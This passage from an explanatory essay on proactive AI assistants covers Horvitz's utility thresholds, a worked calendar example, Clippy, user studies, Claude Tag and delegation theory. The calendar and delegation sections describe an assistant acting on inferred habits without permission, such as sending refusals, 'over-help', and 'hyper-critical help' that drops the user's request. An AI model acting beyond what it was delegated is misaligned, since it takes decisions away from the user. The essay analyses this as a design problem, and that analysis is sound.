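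p* × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The first bracket is what the user gains when the system does something she wanted, and the second is what she loses when it does something she didn't want. So:

p* = loss / (gain + loss)

The probability threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the loss from a wrong action to the gain from a right one. If the loss and gain are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the loss is four times the gain, it is 0.8, and if the loss is 99 times the gain, it is 0.99.

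The threshold can therefore move while the probability stays the same. In Horvitz's examples, it rises when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm. It falls when the user has a bigger screen, because a needless window covers less of what she is looking at, and when she is in a hurry, because going without help is then worse for her.

High stakes can raise or lower the threshold for acting, and the direction is easy to get wrong. For the Apple Watch's fall detection, the stakes should lower it. If leaving an injured person on the floor is 99 times as bad as a needless emergency call, the formula gives a p* of only 0.01. In *AI as Design Material*, a university lecture that teaches Horvitz's rule as a choice to "act, ask or wait", Mutlu instead says the watch has a high threshold and that the stakes justify it. The watch also asks whether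 the wearer is all right and waits 60 seconds before it calls. The question is little trouble to the wearer, and someone who doesn't answer is more likely to be hurt.

### Adding a question

Horvitz includes asking by adding two outcomes, u(D,G) and u(D,¬G), where D stands for dialog. Asking usually does less harm than acting when the user doesn't have the goal, but it is usually less useful when she does, because she must stop to answer. This typically produces two thresholds. The system stays silent below the lower one, asks between the two and acts above the higher one. If questions are annoying enough, however, asking is never the best choice and the original p* still applies.

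Maes and Kozierok's agent also had two thresholds, which its user set by hand. Horvitz's derivation gives a reason for choosing particular values.

In LookOut, Horvitz's meeting-scheduling program, p was the probability that the user would want to open the calendar or schedule something after reading an email. LookOut estimated p from the words of the message with a linear support vector machine, a program that learns to separate two groups of examples by weighting their features. Horvitz's team first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If p was high enough, LookOut searched the text for a date and time and filled in an appointment for the user to check. If it couldn't find a specific time, it displayed the most relevant day, week or month instead.

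LookOut kept learning from its user by storing a message as a relevant example whenever she opened the calendar soon after reading it. Its probability estimate, p, therefore measured what she usually did after such messages, and it had the limits of any record of habits. But a wrong guess did little harm, since it only put an unwanted calendar on the screen.

### Working out the Friday invitation

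Suppose the goal is to refuse this particular invitation, and a design team has settled on these utilities:

| | She wants to refuse | She wants to attend |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 0.75 | 1 |
| **Propose a draft** | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| **Send the refusal** | 1 | 0 |

If she wants to refuse and the system stays silent, she has to write the reply herself, whereas a draft would save her most of that work. If she wants to attend, silence is best, an unneeded draft is a small distraction, and sending a refusal is the worst outcome in the table.

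With only silence and sending available, the expected utilities are:

- Silence: 0.75p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.25p
- Sending: 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

Sending and staying silent have equal expected utility when p = 1 − 0.25p, so 1.25p = 1 and p = 0.80. With a gain of 0.25 and a loss of 1, the short formula also gives 1/1.25 = 0.80. At p = 0.864, silence has an expected utility of 0.784 and sending has 0.864, so the calendar sends the refusal, even though there is about a one in seven chance that this is wrong.

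The expected utility of proposing a draft is 0.90p + 0.85 × (1 − p), or 0.85 + 0.05p. This gives two new thresholds:

- Proposing equals silence when 0.85 + 0.05p = 1 − 0.25p, so 0.30p = 0.15 and p = 0.50.
- Proposing equals sending when 0.85 + 0.05p = p, so 0.95p = 0.85 and p = 0.895.

An estimate of 0.864 falls between them, so the calendar should propose a draft, which has an expected utility of 0.893. Nothing about the user or the invitation has changed. A team that compares only "automatic" with "off" could easily ship a calendar that sends refusals because it never considered the better option of proposing a draft.

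Now suppose the calendar tells the user about the refusal and waits an hour before sending it, and she cancels every wrong one in time. Cancelling takes some attention, so a wrong refusal now has a utility of 0.80 instead of 0. The expected utility of sending becomes p + 0.80 × (1 − p), or 0.80 + 0.20p.

| Option | Expected utility at p = 0.864 |
|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.784 |
| Propose a draft | 0.893 |
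| Send at once | 0.864 |
| Send after a delay | 0.973 |

Sending after a delay is clearly best at 0.864. Proposing is no longer best at any probability, because delayed sending beats silence as soon as p exceeds 0.444. The calendar would then prepare to decline some meetings that its user was more likely to attend than skip, which should make the team suspicious of its assumptions.

The weak assumption is that she always sees the notice. If she catches only half of the wrong refusals, and the rest have a utility of 0 as before, a wrong send is worth 0.40 on average. Proposing is then best again between 0.50 and 0.818. Delayed sending is still best at 0.864, and would be as long as she caught more than about 27 percent of the wrong refusals. A team can measure what share of them people catch.

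### Principles that change the numbers

Horvitz's paper lists twelve principles for mixed-initiative design, several of which directly affect this choice by changing the probability, the utilities or the options.

The principles of considering uncertainty about the user's goals and continuing to learn by observing both affect p. The principle of minimising the harm from poor guesses affects the utilities. For example, a suggestion that disappears when the user ignores it does less harm than one she must close, so the system can make it at a lower probability. An easy way to start or stop the service also reduces the harm from acting when she doesn't want help and from failing to act when she does.

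Another principle is that a system should be less precise when it is less certain, as LookOut was when it showed a whole week. In the Friday case, the calendar could mark the invitation as "probably no" and leave the reply to the user. This is less helpful than declining for the user, but also less likely to be wrong.

His first principle, that automation should offer real value over doing the job by hand, is easy to overlook when building a model. Even an accurate prediction may not justify acting if the task is already easy. Most calendars, for example, already have a "decline" button. If pressing it is so easy that the utility of silence when she wants to refuse is 0.95 instead of 0.75, then silence has an expected utility of 0.957 at p = 0.864, which is higher than that of either proposing a draft or sending one at once.

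### Lumiere and the paperclip

Before LookOut, Microsoft had shipped a famous example of badly judged unrequested help, the Office Assistant in Office 97. It was an animated character, by default a paperclip called Clippit, which most people came to call Clippy. The Assistant grew partly out of Lumiere, a research project started by Horvitz and others in 1993 and described in *The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998).

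Before building a model, the researchers tested whether people could work out what help a user needed. Experts in another room watched users working in the spreadsheet program Excel and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could often identify what someone was trying to do, but they were usually uncertain, and bad advice was harmful. Users took it seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts mistook this for a sign that they had guessed correctly and gave more of the same advice. A system that counts every followed suggestion as a success could make the same mistake.

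The Lumiere prototype used a Bayesian network, which links variables with probabilities for how they influence one another. In the model, users were more likely to need help if they were inexperienced or the task was difficult, and those who needed help were more likely to pause or search through several menus. Since a distraction could also cause a pause, the model treated pauses as uncertain evidence. Older actions counted for less. The Excel version covered about 40 problems. Horvitz and colleagues explain that it estimated both what the user might need help with and how likely she was to want help at that moment.

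Lumiere offered help when this second probability passed a threshold the user had set. The offer appeared in a small window with a slider for changing the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and disappeared, and Lumiere didn't repeat the offer until its leading guesses changed.

The product left out most of this. Horvitz and colleagues report that it covered many more topics, up to thousands of possible goals in each program, but with shallower models. It kept no lasting profile of the user, didn't estimate her competence, and considered only a few simple, recent actions. Above all, it didn't use the probability that the user needed help to decide when to step in, because the Bayesian part worked only when she asked for help. Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project* that a fairly simple set of rules brought the character forward with tips, which the researchers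 had worried would distract people.

One of Clippy's rules fired when somebody started a Word document with "Dear", a name and the return key. Clippy would then remark that the user seemed to be writing a letter and offer to help. Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a memoir by someone who worked on Office at the time, calls this trigger the main mistake. Accepting the offer was also a problem, because it opened a complicated series of forms full of options that most people never used.

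### Why people disliked Clippy

Insiders disagree about whether using more of the research would have saved Clippy. Horvitz's account implies that the product left out the part that mattered. The Hardcore Software memoir says the AI was inadequate for a product with so many commands, and complains that the researcher later blamed the Office team for work they had shared. Both writers had reputations to protect. Neither describes a test with ordinary users comparing Lumiere's threshold with the simple rules, so the missing threshold remains a plausible but unproven explanation for Clippy's failure.

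Experiments provide better evidence on whether people simply dislike unrequested help. In *Be Quiet?*, Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko had 49 students edit a document in an unfamiliar text editor. One group had a printed manual, another had an assistant that answered questions, and a third had an assistant that also made suggestions. A hidden experimenter controlled both assistants, so the suggestions were relevant. Of the 15 students who received suggestions, 12 reacted favourably, even though the students generally had a low opinion of Clippy. Of the 18 who could only ask questions, four liked the idea of adding suggestions. People may therefore dislike the idea of unrequested help but still like it when it is done well.

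The suggestions did not improve the students' performance, and all three groups took about the same time. Later assistants may do better. *Need Help?* reports significant benefits from automatic suggestions in a randomised experiment with a programming assistant based on language models.

Bad guesses alone may not explain the reaction to Clippy either. In a second experiment with 51 students, Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone (2004, *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance*) made half of one assistant's suggestions irrelevant. Students rated the usefulness of these suggestions at 4.2 out of 7, not significantly lower than the 4.6 they gave when all the suggestions were relevant. But when half of the answers to students' own questions were wrong, the rating of those answers fell from 6.4 to 4.6. People seem to forgive an irrelevant suggestion more easily than a wrong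 answer, though with only about ten students in each group, the experiment could have missed a real effect of irrelevant suggestions.

Four students also said Clippy was worse than the assistant in the experiment because they had to deal with its dialog box but could ignore a spoken suggestion. One added that it covered the tools they needed. This fits Horvitz's rule quite well, because how much each wrong guess bothers the user matters as much as the number of wrong guesses.

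Clippy's character probably contributed as well. According to Technologizer's *Bob and Beyond* (2010), the Office team built Clippy with code from Microsoft Bob, an earlier product that had cartoon guides and failed commercially. *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Swartz's Stanford thesis, combined interviews with an experiment and found that an agent's label, appearance and manners can all affect how people respond to it. In both of Xiao and colleagues' experiments, some students disliked the paperclip but were fond of the cat or dog that could replace it.

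The weakest evidence is an account published by Gizmodo, in which the social scientist Clifford Nass showed 25 people a version of Clippy that offered to help them send an angry email to Microsoft, and all of them loved it. This shows that a joke can change a first impression. But Microsoft's early testers had often praised the original Clippy too, so early praise is a poor guide to how people would feel after a month.

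### Choosing when to speak in a team channel

Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, has to make the same kind of choice for a whole team. It puts Anthropic's AI model in the team's Slack channels, where anyone can give it work by mentioning its name (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Tag*, 2026). It can also reply without being mentioned.

At first, a small classifier looked at each new message separately and decided whether Claude should respond. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes a case this missed. One engineer posts a theory about a bug, and another posts evidence that bears on it. Neither message asks for anything, so the classifier ignores both. Together, they show that somebody should check the theory, but neither engineer has the time.

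In August 2026 Anthropic removed the classifier. Claude now makes the decision itself, using the wider conversation, its memory and any standing instructions from the team. It can reply in the channel if it has a short, checkable answer that nobody there already knows. It can also start longer work in a separate thread, pass the message to a task already under way, or say nothing.

Anthropic grades these choices against a rubric that includes how useful a comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether somebody else is better placed to respond. It has not published probabilities or utilities for the choices, but usefulness and confidence correspond loosely to Horvitz's utilities and probability. The third criterion has no equivalent in LookOut, which helped one person with her own email. In a team, even a correct answer can be unwelcome if the colleague who knows the subject best was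 about to give it.

Anthropic also writes that an annoying agent is "worse than an unhelpful one". In terms of the rule, acting wrongly has a lower utility than staying silent wrongly. If acting rightly and staying silent rightly are equally good, this puts the threshold above 0.5, though the company hasn't said how far above.

None of the four moves involves asking permission before starting work, although a reply could be a question. Starting without permission seems reasonable for an investigation in a thread, because the engineers can ignore it and it has to stay within the permissions the team has set. It would be harder to defend if the work included writing to a customer.

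Anthropic reports that the change made Claude "roughly 30% better" at judging when to respond and when not to. The announcement gives no measure, test set or starting point, so the figure could mean that mistakes fell from ten in every hundred messages to seven, or that an average score on the rubric rose by 30 percent. Anthropic also replaced a small classifier with a much more capable model when it added context, so the figure cannot show how much of the improvement came from the context.

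A single figure also doesn't separate needless replies from missed opportunities. If only five messages in a hundred deserved a reply, an assistant that never spoke would be right 95 percent of the time, and a talkative one could raise its score just by saying less. A team choosing a threshold would need separate rates for the two kinds of error. At most, the 30 percent is evidence that the new method did better than the old one by Anthropic's own grading.

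Claude Tag also stops paying close attention to a channel where it repeatedly finds nothing to add, until somebody mentions it. This spares a quiet channel needless comments, but if the channel's work changes, Claude may not notice until someone thinks to mention it. Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* explains that any member can tell Claude to reply in a channel only when mentioned, and that the instruction then applies to everybody there. The person most annoyed by interruptions may therefore end up deciding for the whole team.

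### Can anyone supply the numbers?

The Friday calculation worked because the example supplied the utilities. No real user could say whether an unneeded draft has a utility of 0.85 or 0.80. Xiao and colleagues also object that Horvitz based his principles on intuition and did not validate them empirically. This is a fair objection to the principles, but the rule follows from its assumptions. We still need to test whether anyone can provide inputs good enough to make the rule useful.

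The inputs don't have to be exact, and a designer can check which ones affect the decision. At p = 0.864, the utility of an unneeded draft could fall from 0.85 to 0.64 and proposing would still be the best of the three original options. But if the utility of a wanted draft were 0.86 instead of 0.90, sending at once would be better. The team should therefore focus on how much trouble it is for users to read and approve a draft they wanted, which a short study could measure.

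LookOut also let users choose the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that any such choice implies a set of utilities, so a team can check the choice by working out those utilities. For example, a threshold of 0.95 between staying silent and sending a refusal implies that a wrong refusal is 19 times as bad as a right one is good. A user can probably say how many correct refusals would make up for one embarrassing mistake more easily than she can rate outcomes from 0 to 1.

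The probability may also be wrong. Half the messages in LookOut's first training set were relevant, but most people's email isn't split that evenly. If only one message in ten called for the calendar, a score of 0.80 learned from the balanced set would correspond to a probability of about 0.31, unless the designers corrected for the difference. Learning from the user's own mail could reduce this error over time.

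Small errors in p can change the decision without doing much harm. If the calendar used the raw refusal rate of 0.90 instead of 0.864, the estimate would pass the 0.895 threshold and the calendar would send the refusal. If 0.864 is correct, sending lowers expected utility by only 0.03 compared with proposing a draft. Failing to notice that a habit has ended is much more dangerous. If the real chance of a refusal has dropped to 0.25, sending has an expected utility of only 0.25, while silence has 0.94.

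The rule also treats an estimate of 0.864 the same whether it comes from 20 replies or 2,000. This is correct for a single decision, but the answer to a question can also improve later decisions, especially when the calendar has little data. The Lumiere researchers experimented with calculations of this "value of information". Including it would raise the estimated value of asking in the first weeks with a new user.

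Rare disasters are harder to deal with. Suppose that one wrong refusal in 50 loses an important client, and that the team rates this at −50, well outside Horvitz's scale. The average utility of a wrong immediate send then falls from 0 to −1, and the threshold between proposing and sending rises from 0.895 to 0.949. The rule can account for disasters only if somebody has thought of them and estimated how often they happen, and 20 replies will probably not contain one. It is safer to require the calendar to ask whenever the sender is new or the meeting involves a client, however high the probability, because this exception doesn't depend on the −50 being right.

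Finally, the rule applies to each interruption separately. Each of 40 suggestions in a day could have a positive expected value and the user could still get nothing done. An obvious correction is to lower the utility of asking after each interruption, but this can make the calendar decline an overloaded user's meetings without asking her. If each earlier prompt that day subtracts 0.02, then after two prompts, asking has an expected utility of 0.853 at p = 0.864, which is lower than the 0.864 for sending at once. To keep the calendar from doing this, a designer has to restrict sending separately, or have the calendar collect its drafts for the user to review together.

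## Choosing how far to go and when

How far a system goes and when it acts are separate choices. For example, if a calendar collects its drafts for the user to review together, it interrupts her less often but does just as much of the work. Timing also involves two choices, when to do the work and when to show the result. Software can do the work at three in the morning and show the result at nine.

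### Prepare, suggest or execute

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) separates the three intervention depths by what the user sees and confirms. The calendar assistant prepares a refusal if it keeps the draft hidden, suggests it if it puts the draft in the user's inbox, and executes it if it sends the refusal without her confirmation. Preparation uses computing power and personal data even when the user doesn't notice it. For example, the assistant may have read the minutes of four meetings to write one draft.

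An earlier scale, from Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants*, has four levels.

| Level | What the system does | The Friday invitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Waits for the user to ask | Recommends a reply only on request |
| Notification | Offers help, which the user can ignore | Marks the invitation "recommendation available" |
| Suggestion | Proposes a solution with a reason and expects a yes or no | Asks whether to decline, citing the 18 refusals |
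| Intervention | Chooses, acts and explains | Sends the refusal and gives the reason |

Kraus and colleagues adapted these levels from a five-step continuum by Isbell and Pierce, who had based theirs on Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.

The two scales differ most at the lower end. Kraus and colleagues classify what the user experiences, so a hidden draft would count as "none". The scale by Oh and colleagues has no separate level for telling the user that help exists without showing it. A calendar could use both steps, preparing a draft overnight and then showing only a small mark on the invitation.

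### How depth affects trust

Kraus and colleagues tested the levels with a task in which people planned two do-it-yourself projects, a wooden nesting box and a candle holder made of copper tubes. Each project had five steps, and for each step people chose one of four methods, which earned them up to 30 points. A small humanoid robot sat beside the laptop and helped at one of the four levels. It recommended only the best method, so that mistakes would not affect how far people trusted it. This isolates the effect of depth but makes the test of intervention lenient, because people have little reason to resent a robot that chooses for them if it is always right.

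*Does It Affect You?* (2022) tested the same levels with a robot tutor. Average trust was almost the same whether the tutor waited for questions (5.80), notified (5.70) or suggested (5.77), and level had no significant main effect on trust. Trust rose significantly over the session with the suggesting tutor, and the paper concludes that every strategy except intervention helped to establish trust. But the test for that rise involved only ten people and compared their trust in the robot with an earlier measure of how readily they trust in general, so part of the rise may come from comparing two different measures.

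In *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Kraus and other colleagues also trained a dialogue agent in a simulation and compared it with agents that always used the same level of proactivity.

| Fixed level | Task efficiency | Estimated trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.292 | 3.18 |
| Notification | 0.296 | 3.01 |
| Suggestion | 0.302 | 2.97 |
| Intervention | 0.389 | 2.46 |

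Always intervening was about a third more efficient than never taking the initiative, but trust was 23 percent lower. The trained agent varied its level of initiative, notifying the user in 38 percent of its actions, intervening in 25 percent and doing nothing in 23 percent. It was more efficient than every fixed strategy except constant intervention, and trust stayed close to that for an agent that never takes the initiative. A model generated the trust scores, not people, so the results show that varying the level of initiative is beneficial if the model's estimates of how trust falls are accurate.

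Other evidence also suggests that trust suffers most when a system acts by itself. Kraus and colleagues cite an experiment by Rau and others in which people doing a sea-survival exercise trusted a robot more when it was reactive than when it was highly autonomous. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study lost trust in an agent that skipped a required approval, even though its work was correct. There is much less reason to think that notifying and suggesting affect trust differently.

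### Working while the user is away

Oh and colleagues divide the user's day into interaction time, when she is actively working, and sleep time, the inactive periods in between, whether or not she is actually asleep. A short pause in the middle of a task counts as interaction time. Unrequested work can compete with her own for computing power or a limited allowance of model use during interaction time, but not during sleep time.

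Computer scientists have tested how much a language model gains from working ahead. A model normally receives some background material, c, together with a question, q, and does all its reasoning while the user waits. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, split this into two steps:

1. **Before the question:** S(c) → c′. The model reads the background, guesses what the user might ask, and writes a new version of the material that includes useful inferences.
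2. **After the question:** T(q, c′) → a. The model answers from the new version, using a much smaller budget of computation than it would otherwise need.

For the calendar, c could be the week's invitations and the minutes of recent meetings. Overnight, the model might work out that Friday's meeting will settle the budget and that its organiser has moved it before on request. When the user asks in the morning whether she needs to go, the model has already done most of the reasoning.

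Lin and colleagues tested the method on school and competition maths problems, giving the model the facts first and the question later. Preparing before the question arrived let the model reach the same accuracy with about a fifth of the computation at answering time. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13 percent on the school problems and 18 percent on the competition problems. However, when the model could use a lot of computation for answering, preparation made it slightly worse on the school problems, possibly because its notes contained irrelevant material. OpenAI's o1 model gained little on the competition problems. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

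A shorter wait doesn't necessarily mean less computation in total. Suppose an unprepared answer takes B tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and a prepared one takes B/5. Lin and colleagues treat a token produced while the user waits as ten times as expensive as one produced beforehand. If preparation takes S tokens and the user then asks n questions about the same material, preparing is cheaper when:

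S + 10n(B/5) < 10nB, or S < 8nB

If the user asks one question, preparation can use up to eight times as many tokens as an unprepared answer and still save money. If the user asks nothing, the preparation is wasted. If tokens cost the same at any hour, the limit falls to 0.8nB, where n is the number of questions and B is the number of tokens an unprepared answer uses. In the experiments, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5 with ten questions about the same material.

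The method also worked best when the question was easy to predict from the background. This makes it well suited to systems that learn habits, because a record of what somebody asks every Monday morning is a good guide to what to prepare on Sunday night. Unlike a maths problem, however, a user's plans can change after the assistant has prepared, for example if a colleague cancels a meeting at eight in the morning. The assistant should therefore check its work again just before showing it, or it may offer outdated help, as Pulse sometimes does.

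Sleep time is a good time to prepare but a bad time to execute, because the user isn't there to stop a refusal.

### Five choices for one invitation

Oh and colleagues describe proactive help in terms of five choices. Suppose an invitation to a meeting on Friday at three arrives while the user is writing a report, either on Wednesday or only an hour before the meeting.

| Choice | Options | Arrives on Wednesday | Arrives an hour before |
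|---|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Within the current task, or outside it | Outside | Outside |
| Anticipation horizon | Needed now, later in this active period, or after it | After it, since she can reply on Thursday | Now |
| Activation trigger | A user's request, an event, or the agent's own review | Event | Event |
| Processing timing | Interaction time or sleep time | Sleep time | Interaction time |
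| Intervention depth | Prepare, suggest or execute | Prepare overnight, suggest in the morning | Suggest |

The assistant makes the same prediction in both cases, but with the shorter horizon it can no longer wait until night to do the work.

The trigger determines what kinds of need the system can discover. An assistant that reacts only to new invitations handles each one separately. If it also reviews the past month unprompted, it may notice that the user's Friday habit has ended. A user's request can also lead to work she didn't ask for. In one of Oh and colleagues' examples, an agent fixing one error finds a separate defect nearby and repairs that too.

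The options multiply to 108 combinations, although many make little sense. None of the five choices directly sets when the user sees the result, which is an important omission. Oh and colleagues do discuss presentation when they explain how an agent should use its time, and the horizon sets a deadline for it. But a draft that is ready at three in the morning and needed by noon could appear when the user wakes up, during her first meeting or when she next opens her inbox.

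### Two experiments with programmers

Experiments on programming assistants show how much timing matters. In *Need Help?*, 65 students spent 20 minutes programming with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions.

| Proactive version | Increase in test cases passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the edited code | 12.1% | 80% |
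| More frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant. The frequent version waited as little as 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and displayed five at a time instead of three. Students found it distracting and annoying even though it helped them pass more tests. The researchers also removed some of the instructions that guided its suggestions, so frequency may not be the only reason they disliked it.

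Some of the improvement may come from access to the student's code rather than from the assistant's initiative, because the proactive assistants could see the code and the ordinary chat assistant could not. One student preferred the proactive version because it could see the code. A fairer test would compare the proactive assistants with a chat assistant that can read the code but responds only when asked.

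In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 computer science students completed one task with each of three assistants. One responded only to requests. Another could send messages and edit code unasked, and a third also had a visible cursor and conversations attached to particular lines of code. Students took about 19 seconds to make sense of each action by the proactive assistants, compared with 34.5 seconds for the one that waited, but they finished their tasks no faster with the proactive assistants. They passed every test in 50 of the 54 tasks, which left little room for the kind of gain in output that *Need Help?* found.

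Students found both proactive assistants more disruptive than the one that waited. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.56 for the assistant that waited, 4.61 for the proactive one without a cursor and 3.78 for the proactive one with a cursor. Pu and colleagues conclude that the visible presence reduced disruption, but the difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant.

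The timing results are more useful to a designer. The proactive assistants took the initiative 398 times. Students engaged with 53 percent of these attempts, ignored or missed 35 percent, and found 12 percent disruptive. Help worked best at the boundaries between small tasks, for instance after a student had changed several lines or run the program. But students ignored about half of the messages that came at one such boundary, when they completed a block of code. Many of these messages just acknowledged the work and offered more help.

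Pu and colleagues had also treated inactivity as a sign of low mental workload, but students who stopped typing were often thinking hard. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, got a better result by letting people decide what counted as being stuck. The 66 participants solved sliding-block puzzles and could get help by pressing a button or have it arrive after a period of inactivity they had set. Performance was similar, but people who used the timer viewed the AI more positively. The AI always played the shortest solution, so the study can't show how people would feel about a timer that brings bad advice.

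Some students in Pu and colleagues' study also reported losing control or understanding less of their code. One said that "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt". Half of the students came to rely on the AI to write the code and reviewed its work. The researchers did not test how well anyone understood the finished program, so the evidence for reduced understanding comes only from interviews.

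### Ideas that arrive while someone is writing

Writers also stop typing to think, and they may not yet know what they want to say. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, gave 16 employees of a software company an editor in which they could design their own AI "partners". A writer might create one that offers evidence, with a written condition telling it to step in when a claim lacks support. The partners could respond when the writer paused, finished a sentence or selected some text. Most of the 54 partners they created used all three triggers, and participants relied on the written conditions to narrow down when help was relevant. In the calendar example, a new invitation would likewise be a reason to check the situation, and an unfamiliar sender might be a reason to speak up.

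Over a week, the partners offered help 1,100 times, and writers ignored 58 percent of the offers. The figure depended on the trigger.

| Trigger | Offers | Ignored | Opened for ideas | Led to a request for AI edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

The writers could ignore an offer with very little effort. Each offer appeared as a small tag beside the text with the partner's name and an emoji, and it faded after 15 seconds. This may explain why the writers rated the timing at 7.85 out of 10 even though they ignored most offers. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they wrote better or faster with the partners.

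A writer who receives a suggestion while she is still forming a thought may adopt it and never develop her own idea. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this, but they acknowledge that unrequested help may affect what writers notice and pursue. Several participants worried that having the AI write too readily would narrow the directions they explored. One participant said that an unexpected suggestion about a software bug had become "a kind of my idea". This may be good collaboration, or the suggestion may have displaced an idea of his own. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what he might have thought of without it.

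The tag protects the writer somewhat, since she never reads the idea if she ignores the tag. Text that completes her sentence on the screen protects her less, because she may read it before deciding whether she wants it. Similarly, if the user is still making up her mind about the Friday invitation, "recommendation available" leaves her freer to think than "Decline?" does. This is a good reason to keep notification as a separate level.

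### A table for choosing

Mutlu lists the user's attention, the cost of an error and time pressure among the factors that should determine when a system acts, asks or waits. The table below combines these factors and marks whether each recommendation rests mainly on evidence or judgement.

| | Focused on other work | At a natural break | Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo, can wait** | Prepare, and show it at the next break (evidence) | Suggest (evidence) | Prepare, and suggest on her return (evidence) |
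| **Easy to undo, urgent** | Show a small cue that she can ignore (judgement) | Suggest at once (judgement) | Execute and report (judgement) |
| **Hard to undo, can wait** | Prepare (judgement) | Suggest, and wait for approval (judgement) | Prepare (judgement) |
| **Hard to undo, urgent** | Interrupt and ask (judgement) | Ask at once (judgement) | Try to reach her; otherwise wait, unless she approved a rule beforehand (judgement) |

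The evidence for the first two cells comes mostly from people writing code or prose. The evidence for the third comes from people judging imagined scenarios. They accepted work prepared while they were away far more readily than help that competed with what they were doing. The other nine cells rest on judgement because the programming and writing studies tested help that people could easily reject or reverse, and none varied how urgent the help was.

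Drafting a reply to the Friday invitation belongs in the top row of the table, and sending one belongs in the lower half. If the invitation arrives an hour before the meeting while the user is on a plane, the calendar should leave it unanswered, since a late reply will usually do less harm than a wrong refusal. The fall-detecting watch is in the same cell, but the user could die if it waits. Designers therefore have to choose the response in that cell separately for each kind of action, preferably with the user's agreement before she is out of reach.

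## Settling what the system may do and who answers for it

A record of a user declining 18 of her last 20 Friday invitations is good evidence of what she wants, but it doesn't give her calendar assistant permission to decline the next one. The assistant would have permission if, for example, she had agreed before a flight that it could decline certain meetings. A colleague who noticed that she always skips the Friday meeting would not feel free to write to the organiser in her name. It is easier to confuse evidence with permission in software, because the assistant already has access to her email and nothing technical stops it from sending a refusal. She gave it that access for some purposes, and the designer has to work out which unrequested acts those purposes cover.

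### Delegating a task

*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) gives the most detailed account of this, for software whose independence can change with the situation. In delegation, one party (the client) wants another (the contractor) to do something and relies on it in her own plan. Falcone and Castelfranchi write the delegated task as τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is its intended result. In the Friday example, α might be sending a refusal and g a free afternoon. The contractor *adopts* the task if it takes on the goal because the client has it.

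Delegation can be weak or strict. In weak delegation, the client relies on something she expects the contractor to do anyway, without a request or agreement. For example, a user delegates weakly when she stops opening Friday invitations because the calendar seems to deal with them. In strict delegation, the contractor knows the client is relying on it and accepts the task, and both know what they have agreed.

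A system that learns habits can drift into weak delegation without anyone deciding on it. A calendar declines a meeting, the user doesn't object, and the calendar declines another. After a few months she relies on it, and they seem to have an arrangement. But she may never have noticed the first refusal, and her idea of what the arrangement covers may differ from the designer's.

Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition of being "entitled" to do something is more useful here than their definition of delegation. The contractor is entitled to a task when it is common knowledge between the two that the client has committed herself not to oppose it or be astonished by it. This condition is demanding, because a calendar may have learned that a user declines Friday meetings without her knowing that it has, or that it will act on the pattern. Showing her the rule and having her confirm it would give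 both sides the same information. A team can also use the definition to check any unrequested act quickly, by asking whether the user would be astonished to find out about it.

### How much the user leaves open

A user can specify a task completely or hardly at all. "Send Priya the words 'Sorry, I can't come on Friday' now" is a closed delegation, because the calendar only has to execute it. "Keep my Friday afternoon free" is open, because the calendar has to choose how. A delegation is also open if the calendar has to decide when it applies, as in "decline if it makes sense to".

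Falcone and Castelfranchi consider some openness unavoidable, because the client often lacks the up-to-date local knowledge needed to specify everything. They also accept that the more a contractor can plan and choose for itself, the more likely it is to do something the client did not expect. A user who says "keep Friday free" may expect a calendar assistant to decline three invitations, then find that it has moved a twelve-person meeting.

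Delegating a task also means deciding who checks the result. The client can check it, leave the check to the contractor, give it to someone else, or skip it. A calendar that declines invitations and then evaluates whether it was right to decline them does both the task and the check. Many designers will settle this by default, since the feature works without anyone checking.

The paper also separates two kinds of initiative that are often both called "proactive". In the first, the contractor has a task and chooses when to do it. In the second, it helps without being asked or does more than was asked. A calendar that applies a Friday rule its user has approved shows only the first kind, while one that infers the rule and acts on it shows the second. In the second case, it becomes doubtful whether the calendar is entitled to act.

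### Help that goes beyond the request

Suppose the user does ask the calendar to draft a refusal for this Friday's invitation, because she wants the afternoon free. Falcone and Castelfranchi would classify four possible responses as follows.

| What the calendar does | Kind of help | Relation to her request |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the refusal | Literal help | Does exactly what she delegated |
| Drafts the refusal and sends it | Over-help | Carries her plan further than she asked |
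| Drafts a proposal to meet on Monday instead | Critical help | Achieves the result she wanted by a different action |
| Accepts the invitation because the budget is on the agenda | Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest she had not considered and drops what she asked for |

The kinds can also combine. If the calendar sent the Monday proposal itself, it would be giving critical over-help.

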